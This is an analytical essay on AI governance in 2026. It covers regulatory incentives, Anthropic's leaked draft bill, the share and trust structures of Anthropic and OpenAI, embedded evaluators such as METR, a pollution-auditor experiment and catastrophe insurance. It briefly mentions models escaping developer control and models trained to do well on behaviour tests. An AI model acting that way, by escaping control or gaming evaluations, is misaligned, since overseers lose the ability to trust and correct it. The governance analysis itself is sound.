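A company with this aim would oppose exemptions for small firms. Yet when Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it praised the exemptions for startups and smaller companies, saying they are less likely to build powerful models and shouldn't carry needless burdens. A draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

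These exemptions largely refute the claim about startups, but firms just above the threshold still face a milder problem. If complying cost every covered developer $5 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 1% of revenue from a company earning $500 million and 0.01% from one earning $50 billion. SB 53 also required the least change from leading developers, which already did much of what it required.

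OpenAI's record doesn't fit well with the accusation that it wanted licensing to keep out competitors. Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency for powerful AI to the US Senate in May 2023. Two years later, when OpenAI had more competitors, he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". If the company had wanted licences as a barrier, its support for them should have grown. His earlier support may have carried little risk because no such law was likely to pass.

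### "Opposition to regulation is bought by investors"

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs, backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Bot Mutiny cites The Intercept's finding that the super PAC Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. This arrangement makes the money harder to trace, and a watchdog alleges that it broke disclosure rules.

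The claim that donations "bought" lawmakers' opposition implies that the opposition would shrink without the money. If that is true, lawmakers should change position after receiving it, and few people without funding should hold the same view. Donors pick candidates who already agree with them, so a match between a donation and a vote is weak evidence that the money changed the vote. A better test would compare lawmakers' positions before and after the donations with those of similar lawmakers who received nothing.

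Some opponents of regulation have no obvious investment to protect, such as the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have argued against acting on speculative estimates of future AI risk. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, says that lawmakers should first understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Industry opponents also argue that a patchwork of state laws is complicated to follow, and whether fifty sets of rules cost more to follow than one doesn't depend on what Casado's firm owns. Anyone who dismisses Leading the Future's candidates as bought would also have to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to Amodei's million dollars.

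### "The safety movement says what its funders want"

Much of the AI safety movement's money is linked to AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplied most of Coefficient Giving's grants, was an early investor in Anthropic. If funders decided what safety groups say, those groups would treat Anthropic leniently and change their positions when their donors changed.

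The Center for AI Safety has publicly opposed Anthropic, and safety advocates led the criticism of the company's draft federal bill. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) includes Bores among these critics, even though Public First, to which Amodei had donated, supported his campaign.

In 2025, OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed Encode, partly to find out whether Musk was funding it. Encode said he wasn't, and OpenAI said it wanted to know why the group had taken Musk's side in his lawsuit against the company. Publishing a full list of donors would be a cheaper way to settle such questions.

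A selection effect is more plausible than direct control. Funders decide which groups grow, so someone who thinks the risk of extinction is overblown will struggle to get a grant from people who worry about it. The movement can then look more unanimous than informed opinion is.

Critics also argue that attention to extinction draws concern away from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

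The 2026 campaign fits that result, since Sledge found public anger growing over data centres and jobs in a year full of warnings about catastrophe. People can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, but grant money and lawmakers' time are much closer to fixed. The experiments can't show whether a research funder or a congressional committee neglects biased hiring software because it is focused on extinction risk.

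### Anthropic's draft bill, clause by clause

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A private draft is often better evidence of what a company wants than its speeches are, because lawmakers can copy the wording into law. The table draws on Hashim and on Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

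| Clause | Effect on Anthropic | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators check developers, and report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours | Cost | Evaluators certify themselves, and the developer can pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| Rules on security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research | Cost | Rivals with weaker security would pay more |
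| Commerce must persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court gives its view no deference | Help | A judge also guards against political abuse |
| A block requires a foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | Help | The figures mirror California's laws |
| No other agency or official can suspend a model, and states can't do so over catastrophic risk | Help | All developers benefit |
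| Federal law replaces some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | Help | Child-safety and civil-rights laws stay in force |
| Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe | Help | A hostile government couldn't tighten the rules either |

The danger must also come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The blocking power would not cover a model likely to cause $900 million of damage and 40 deaths.

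Self-certification weakens the costliest clause. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The blocking clause is also one-sided because, as Calvin points out, it requires the court to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. This may matter less than it seems, because Commerce has to prove a grave danger before the court can act, but it would matter a good deal in a borderline case.

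Hashim thinks business interests won out over safety. He also sees a company protecting itself from a government that had targeted it. Anthropic had good reason to fear the government, which had used export controls earlier in 2026 to force it to withdraw its Fable model. LawAI took the incident as proof that the country needed a transparent and legally sound way to deal with dangerous models. A lawyer with no shares in Anthropic might therefore have wanted a judge involved too. Fear of officials doesn't explain the self-certified evaluators as well, because Congress could write minimum qualifications into the law itself.

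The draft also falls short of what Anthropic had called for in public. The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that in June the company told Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law. The policy framework it released that month included compulsory tests and penalties based on a developer's worldwide revenue, which would rise with repeated violations (Quartz, 2026). Those proposals would have cost Anthropic money, which is evidence against the view that it wanted only protection for itself.

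Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that congressional offices had asked to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft left out some provisions the company would like in law. He promised to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate whether a developer can shut a model down. He defended requiring the government to meet a meaningful test before blocking a model, comparing the test to those for emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He would let the government take a model down first and argue in court afterwards.

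According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei later said that he hadn't read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task. If so, the draft is poor evidence of his motives. It is still decent evidence about the company, because the staff who turned the company's principles into clauses resolved most of the open questions in its favour.

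### Whether demands for evidence serve delay

Opponents of a rule often say that the evidence for it isn't good enough yet. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used this argument to delay regulation, and that it could delay AI regulation too. Companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons not to produce more, so the missing evidence may never be collected. For example, lawyers advise firms against writing down the dangers of their products, since an opposing lawyer could show the document to a jury.

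Past safety can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth.

The paper responds by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, such as releasing a certain type of model. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by making them register models, assess risks or report incidents. Thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule quickly, because the rule would produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 process measures. By its count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025 and the United States one.

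The paper considers the cost of process rules small but doesn't measure it, and calls the downside of a registration requirement "practically negligible". It accepts that information from these rules could lead to stricter ones later, but argues that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers.

The paper's main target is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. The paper charges that five of the article's 17 authors had industry positions that they didn't disclose. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies including Databricks, Together.ai and World Labs. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the article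 gave only their personal views, but it didn't say who they were or where they worked.

The charge of poor disclosure is sound, because a lawmaker reading a policy proposal should be able to see such stakes in the document. The paper's phrase "conveniently hidden" is too strong for jobs that anyone could look up. The five affiliations also don't show that the other 12 authors, or the argument, were wrong. The critics have a smaller stake of their own, since compulsory documentation would give academics like them more to study.

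The two sides are also closer than they appear. Bommasani and colleagues set their high standard only for highly committal policies, and *Pitfalls* agrees that weak evidence can justify delaying substantive rules. The 2024 article had called for incident reporting and a registry but did not say what regulators should do about them. Bommasani and colleagues' follow-up in *Science*, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), argued that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it.

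Asking whether a speaker supports rules that would produce evidence can help distinguish a sincere demand for evidence from a delaying tactic. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, saying that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Someone who opposes both kinds of law and can't say what finding would change their mind is probably trying to delay regulation.

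## Choosing company structures that limit the pull of profit

While laws on frontier AI remain unsettled, a company's charter and share classes largely determine who can stop a dangerous release. Whether those people would stop it depends partly on what they would lose by doing so and who can remove them. A chief executive with a large shareholding can cancel a launch quickly, but loses money by doing it. An outside director on a fixed fee has little money at stake, but may be voted out if shareholders elect the board and are angry about the decision.

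| Structure | Who can stop a release | What stopping it costs them | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | The board, as in any company | Value of any shares they hold | Shareholders |
| Nonprofit control | Company directors whom the nonprofit appoints | Money for the nonprofit, if it owns shares | The nonprofit's board |
| Trust that elects directors | The directors, but not the trustees | Little for trustees who own no shares | The trustees, unless someone changes the trust's powers |
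| Founder voting shares | Founders, if they run the company or control its board | Wealth and rank | Nobody, while the shares keep their votes |
| Safety committee with a veto | The committee | Depends on members' shares and other posts | Whoever appoints the committee |

Profit caps and pay tied to safety results change what people lose by stopping a release, but they don't give anyone new power to stop one.

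### A duty that only shareholders can enforce

Anthropic and the commercial arm of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. This gives a board a legal basis for turning down money. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong owner, refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders because he offered so much more than their advisers' valuation. The board of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

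But the duty permits caution without requiring it. Directors decide how much weight to give the public benefit, and a benefit to humanity is much harder to measure than profit. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the two, so a member of the public harmed by a model can't sue under this duty. A board could fail by approving every profitable release and describing each one as good for humanity. The company's public reports would then list many achievements but no decision in which it gave something up.

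### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 divides votes from money. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the main classes of share:

- **Class A** is what the public can buy. Each share has one vote, but together they never carry more than 49.9%.
- **Class F** is a single share, held through a company that the seven founders own. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything, including the election of every director the trust doesn't pick. If most of the founders can't agree, it votes in the same proportions as the public. It lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days.
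- **Class T** is a single share that lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board. It has no end date.
- **Class N** has almost no votes. Its holders are mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google.

The trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, so a delayed release costs them no share value. But they could have other conflicts of interest. For example, the chair runs a large health charity, and charities may receive much of the money Anthropic's founders have pledged.

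The trustees could stop a release only slowly, because they can't block it themselves and would have to persuade the directors they elected or replace them. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), they get advance notice of certain major actions, which gives them some time, but those actions need not include an ordinary release. The trustees may also struggle to judge the danger. They are the charity's chief executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and one seat is empty. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

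The trust's powers can also be amended. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. The trust is therefore weakest when the founders and most of the staff want a release that the trustees would stop. An amendment would appear in the company's filings, but it would be harder to tell if trustees were avoiding conflict by electing only directors the founders like. A long series of contested releases without any public disagreement would be only weak evidence of this.

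### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation then owned 26% of the company, Microsoft owned about 27%, and other investors and current and former employees owned the rest. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted a list of conditions. The memorandum signed with the California Attorney General (2025) includes these:

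- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but only observes the company's. A second Foundation director had to leave the company's board within a year.
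- The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to give up its sole right to appoint the company's directors.

This duty is stronger than a benefit corporation's usual duty to balance competing interests, and someone other than a shareholder can enforce it. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

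The Foundation still has a lot to lose. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, so a delay that took 1% off the share price would have cost it $1.3 billion. It also holds a warrant, a right to extra shares that pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or about 17% a year. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. The warrant pays nothing for moderate success, so it makes a gamble more attractive than ordinary shares alone would. The committee is not allowed to consider any of this money, but that rule can't prevent motivated reasoning.

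Shareholders can also remove the company's directors with a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This is unlikely for now, because if the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it, which couldn't happen without Microsoft. Removal would become easier if new share issues shrank the Foundation's stake.

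The overlap between the two boards is a more immediate weakness. At the restructuring, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so if the Foundation's board used its power to dismiss the company's directors, it would mostly be dismissing its own members.

The committee's veto depends on what its part-time members learn from staff about what a model did in testing. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, told the committee that the handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an obvious interest in that account, but the committee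 could check it by asking staff in private.

OpenAI has also shown signs of caution. In August, it announced that it was slowing development and releases because of security and alignment concerns (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, 2026). Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, joined the committee in September. He wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A company that wanted a committee to simply approve its decisions would be unlikely to choose him. But outsiders can't tell whether the committee ordered the slowdown, and Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's security incidents, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026).

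*Not For Private Gain* suggests looking for full-time committee staff, written reasons for each major decision, and publication of the 2024 document that defines the committee's powers. If none of these appears, outsiders have little way to tell whether the committee examined a release carefully before approving it.

### When OpenAI's board used its power

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did once use its power against the chief executive, Sam Altman, when it fired him on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it.

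On paper, few boards have been better protected from the pull of profit. The directors answered to no shareholder, and their main duty was to humanity (Fortune, 2023). The outside directors also held no equity.

Altman returned within five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many had money at stake, because a planned sale of employee shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Some investors considered suing. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman then left the board.

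The board controlled the legal entity, but the people who made it valuable could leave, and a rich partner with its own computers was ready to hire them. The three questions therefore need a fourth, about what happens if staff, investors and suppliers refuse to go along. The employees' financial interest isn't the only explanation for their revolt. The board gave them almost no details, so even a sympathetic employee could say little in its defense.

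The crisis also did not test a safety veto. An outside law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not over product safety or the pace of development. A board that held back one model and showed staff the failed tests would be asking much less of them than one that removed a popular chief executive. Staff might also be more likely to support such a decision now. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees who signed Pacing the Frontier, a 2026 petition about the speed of AI development.

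Altman's removal and return prompted OpenAI's restructuring, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The nonprofit, which had managed the whole business, kept its veto on safety matters and its right to appoint directors but lost general control over commercial decisions.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its directors still have a duty to balance profit against public benefit, but many more shareholders can now sue to enforce it. Shareholders need 2% of a private Delaware benefit corporation's shares to sue over this balance, but $2 million worth is enough once the company is listed. An investor could sue over too little caution, but investors who lose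 money when a release is delayed have a stronger motive to sue.

A stock market listing also requires a company to publish regular accounts and describe its risks to investors, who can sue if it misleads them. These disclosures give outsiders evidence, though a company selling shares has reasons to sound normal. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

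Public shareholders can't vote out Anthropic's board, so the usual threat from impatient investors is weak. But a falling share price still puts pressure on directors, because it makes it harder to recruit staff with stock and to raise more money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares simply because Anthropic is a benefit corporation, which would give directors a reason to reassure them.

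Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic has also committed to $417 billion of future leases for computing power and infrastructure. It will owe this money whether or not a model is ready. But Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in hand before the listing, so Anthropic could probably survive a delay of several months, though a long pause would be harder to survive.

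OpenAI filed confidentially for its own stock market listing in June 2026 but had not settled the timing, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). A listing would not by itself free OpenAI's directors from the rule against considering share value in safety decisions, because that rule is part of an agreement with California that ends only if both sides consent in writing.

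### Profit caps and pay tied to safety

OpenAI once limited what its investors could earn. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that any profit above 100 times an investor's original holding would have gone to the nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring removed the caps.

A cap on investors' returns weakens the pull of profit only near the limit. Suppose an investor puts in $10 million and can receive at most $1 billion. If the stake is worth $200 million and a rushed release would double it, the investor gains as much from rushing as someone with no cap. Once the stake reaches $1 billion, the investor gains nothing more, but the nonprofit that collects the surplus then has its own reason to want the release. Caps can also disappear when a company needs capital. OpenAI removed its caps publicly, but it had not disclosed the details of the latest ones, so outsiders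 could not calculate how much they had restrained anyone.

Tying pay to safety affects the managers who make everyday decisions. Microsoft tried this with cybersecurity after hackers broke into US officials' email in 2023. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses would depend on security. That year the chief executive, Satya Nadella, had his cash bonus roughly halved at his request. His total pay still rose 63%, to $79 million, mostly because of stock. A safety bonus has little effect if a faster launch adds far more to the value of an executive's shares.

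A bonus for having few incidents rewards managers for not recording them. It would be safer to reward staff for finding problems, keep safety testers' pay independent of launch dates, and hold back part of executives' pay for several years so that hidden failures have time to surface. A listed company has to explain its top executives' pay, so outsiders can check how much depends on safety and who scores it. Full safety bonuses in a year of serious incidents would suggest that the scheme isn't working. California's memorandum requires independent directors to run OpenAI's pay committee, but it doesn't require pay to depend on safety.

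### Whether founder control protects a mission

Founders who can't be voted out can refuse a lucrative deal, tolerate a fall in the share price and keep a promise that other shareholders would drop. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepts that Anthropic's structure could protect long-term research in this way. Anthropic's refusals to sell to Chinese companies and to lift its limits on military use fit this argument. But the company made those choices before it went public, so they don't show that the founders needed a special share to make them.

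Founder control needn't be bad for investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. The gap may exist because founders of the most sought-after companies can demand extra votes. Shareholder returns also don't measure harm to anyone else.

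The opposing argument is that founder control only changes whose financial stake influences decisions. Anthropic's founders own about a tenth of the company and will own about 2% after giving away 80% of their shares, but Class F lets them keep 50.1% of the vote. At the offer price, each will keep about $4 billion. If a delay cut the share price by 10%, each would lose around $400 million personally and $1.6 billion in planned donations. A founder who expects those donations to save lives has an unselfish reason to release the model on time.

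Founders can misjudge risks even when money isn't influencing them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists overconfidence and the winner's curse among the problems of a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups. The winner's curse means that the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. Likewise, the AI company that races hardest may be the one that most underestimates the danger. A founder with a permanent majority is difficult to correct.

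Founder control protects whatever goals the founders have. The same kind of share structure gives Mark Zuckerberg a majority of the votes at Meta, which has no comparable safety mission. Founder control is a good defence against outside shareholders who care less about safety than the founders do, but not against the founders' own mistakes. Only the trust could correct those mistakes at Anthropic, so the worst sign would be a disputed release followed by a change to the trust's powers or the resignation of the directors it had elected.

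## Setting up outside checks: auditors, insurers, whistleblower law and public ratings

Boards, trustees and founders learn about a model's dangers mostly from the company's own staff. An outside auditor can check what the staff report, but an auditor that the company chooses and pays has a financial reason to be lenient. It may lose the client if it is strict, and will probably keep the client and may attract others if it is not.

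### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many factories likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their pollution and reported to the state regulator. The state limited how long an auditor could work for one factory and could disqualify anyone who filed false reports, but these safeguards achieved little. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

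The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a new system with four parts:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges came back unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
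- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors who came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely put a factory within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%, to roughly 6% of all readings. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they also reported more truthfully under the new one. This comes very close to the counterfactual test, because the same people did the same job and only their incentives differed. It also suggests that the auditors didn't need to be replaced with more honest people.

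Factories under the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other factories about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to lose if auditors reported honestly.

Because the researchers introduced the parts as a package, they can't tell how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Repeat checks alone, for example, would do little because factories could keep hiring auditors known for leniency. The same problem affects rules like the one in Anthropic's draft bill, which let an AI company pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The company could still give its next contract to a more lenient evaluator.

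### Translating the reform for AI

| In Gujarat | A matching rule for AI | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A public body picks the evaluator from an approved list | Few organisations are qualified |
| Flat fee from a central fund | Every frontier company pays a levy, and the fund pays evaluators the full cost of the work | Somebody has to set the levy and resist pressure to cut it |
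| Unannounced repeat readings | A second team repeats a random sample of the tests with the same access | More people see the company's secrets |
| Pay for accuracy | Evaluators earn more when a second team confirms their findings | Nobody has a true reading to compare them with |

Gujarat's experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, but only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model for dangerous behaviour. Assigning evaluators by lottery would therefore soon send the same one back to the same company. It would still help to have a public body choose the evaluator instead of the company, even if it only rotated among three or four.

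The lack of a clear measurement is harder to fix. Two engineers who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar results, and the law sets the limit. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of people losing control of AI. Companies publish results on tests of a model's behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the model to do well on them. Cotra works for METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, so her doubts about what evaluators can verify don't make her employer look better.

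An accuracy bonus could also backfire when there is no known correct result to compare evaluators' findings against. If evaluators earned more by agreeing with a second team, both teams might stick to conventional judgements. Paying for each confirmed fault would avoid that but encourage evaluators to collect trivial faults. A flat fee with random repeat tests seems a better start, and accuracy bonuses could wait until the measurements improve.

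The Gujarat auditors also reported to a regulator that could close a factory or cut off its electricity. An honest report on an AI model will change a company's behaviour less if the only consequence is bad publicity.

### Evaluators inside frontier companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. The problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version couldn't have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which testers can't judge from the model alone. Apollo wants to work inside companies as an evaluator, so it would gain if they accepted this argument, but the timing of the break-in supports it.

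Companies have begun to give outside evaluators more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, including their most capable models at the time. In September 2026 Anthropic went further and committed to embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. By mid-October, six METR staff were using Anthropic's offices and equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

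Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes it a condition that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR goes further. It relies mainly on donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier companies, although it accepts free use of the companies' models.

Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic has also chosen as an evaluator, has different interests. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a finding that frightened its clients could cost it sales. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators may see or how they report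 it.

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can remove non-public information from METR's reports, but METR may disclose the removal and whether a finding depended on the missing material.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much those terms matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

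Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the main conclusion. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion, so the decision doesn't show that Anthropic was hiding a bad answer. But an evaluator with a legal right to the data could have insisted on finishing the check.

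When a British House of Commons committee asked about the missing evidence, Anthropic declined to show it to them. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. Gujarat's repeat readings suggest a way to ease that trade-off. A second evaluator could examine the same secret evidence and publish only whether it agreed with METR.

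Private access can still give the public useful information. In August, Anthropic announced that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a note that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement wasn't false, but it sounded more reassuring than the private one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but says the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

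Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to the company, too small, and unable to stay without permission. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It also disclosed that one person on the Anthropic assessment had declined a job offer from the company, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

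METR has publicly criticised Anthropic, which is good evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. Gyges's point about permission is harder to answer, because METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR refuses the companies' money, so it avoids part of the Gujarat auditors' problem, but a company can still end the arrangement, as firms could with those auditors.

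### Making companies insure against catastrophe

Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders by making it pay for that harm. It works poorly for catastrophes because the damages can exceed everything the company owns, which makes the company what lawyers call "judgment-proof".

In an invented example, a company with $50 billion of assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $1 billion a year would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm to society by $2.5 billion a year. How much the company itself would save depends on the rules. The example assumes that insurance premiums equal the expected payout.

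| Rule | What the safeguard saves the company each year |
|---|---|
| Liability, no insurance | $0.25 billion |
| Compulsory cover for all the harm, priced by risk | $2.5 billion |
| Compulsory cover for the first $100 billion, priced by risk | $0.75 billion |
| Compulsory cover for all the harm, at one price for everybody | Nothing |

Only the second rule makes the safeguard worth buying. The last rule creates moral hazard, meaning that the company has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because someone else now pays for its accidents.

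Insurance raises safety only if insurers can tell careful companies from careless ones and charge the careless ones more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists other things insurers can do, such as inspecting a company, making it bear part of each loss, refusing cover until it adopts a safety practice, and paying for safety research. But some insurers have charged too little to win customers, and some have encouraged clients to meet requirements only on paper or to hide information that could be used in court.

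According to the article, insurance is likely to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than the customer, since companies already lose business when their products fail their users. An insurer that may have to pay for a rare disaster also has reason to be more pessimistic about the risk than an overconfident founder.

It recommends a narrow requirement to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, the few large developers would jointly own a single specialised insurer that covered them all. Each would then help pay for the others' accidents, which would give it a reason to want strict inspections. A single insurer would also have no rival to undercut. The law would ban pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they cover, because they would leave the risk with that company.

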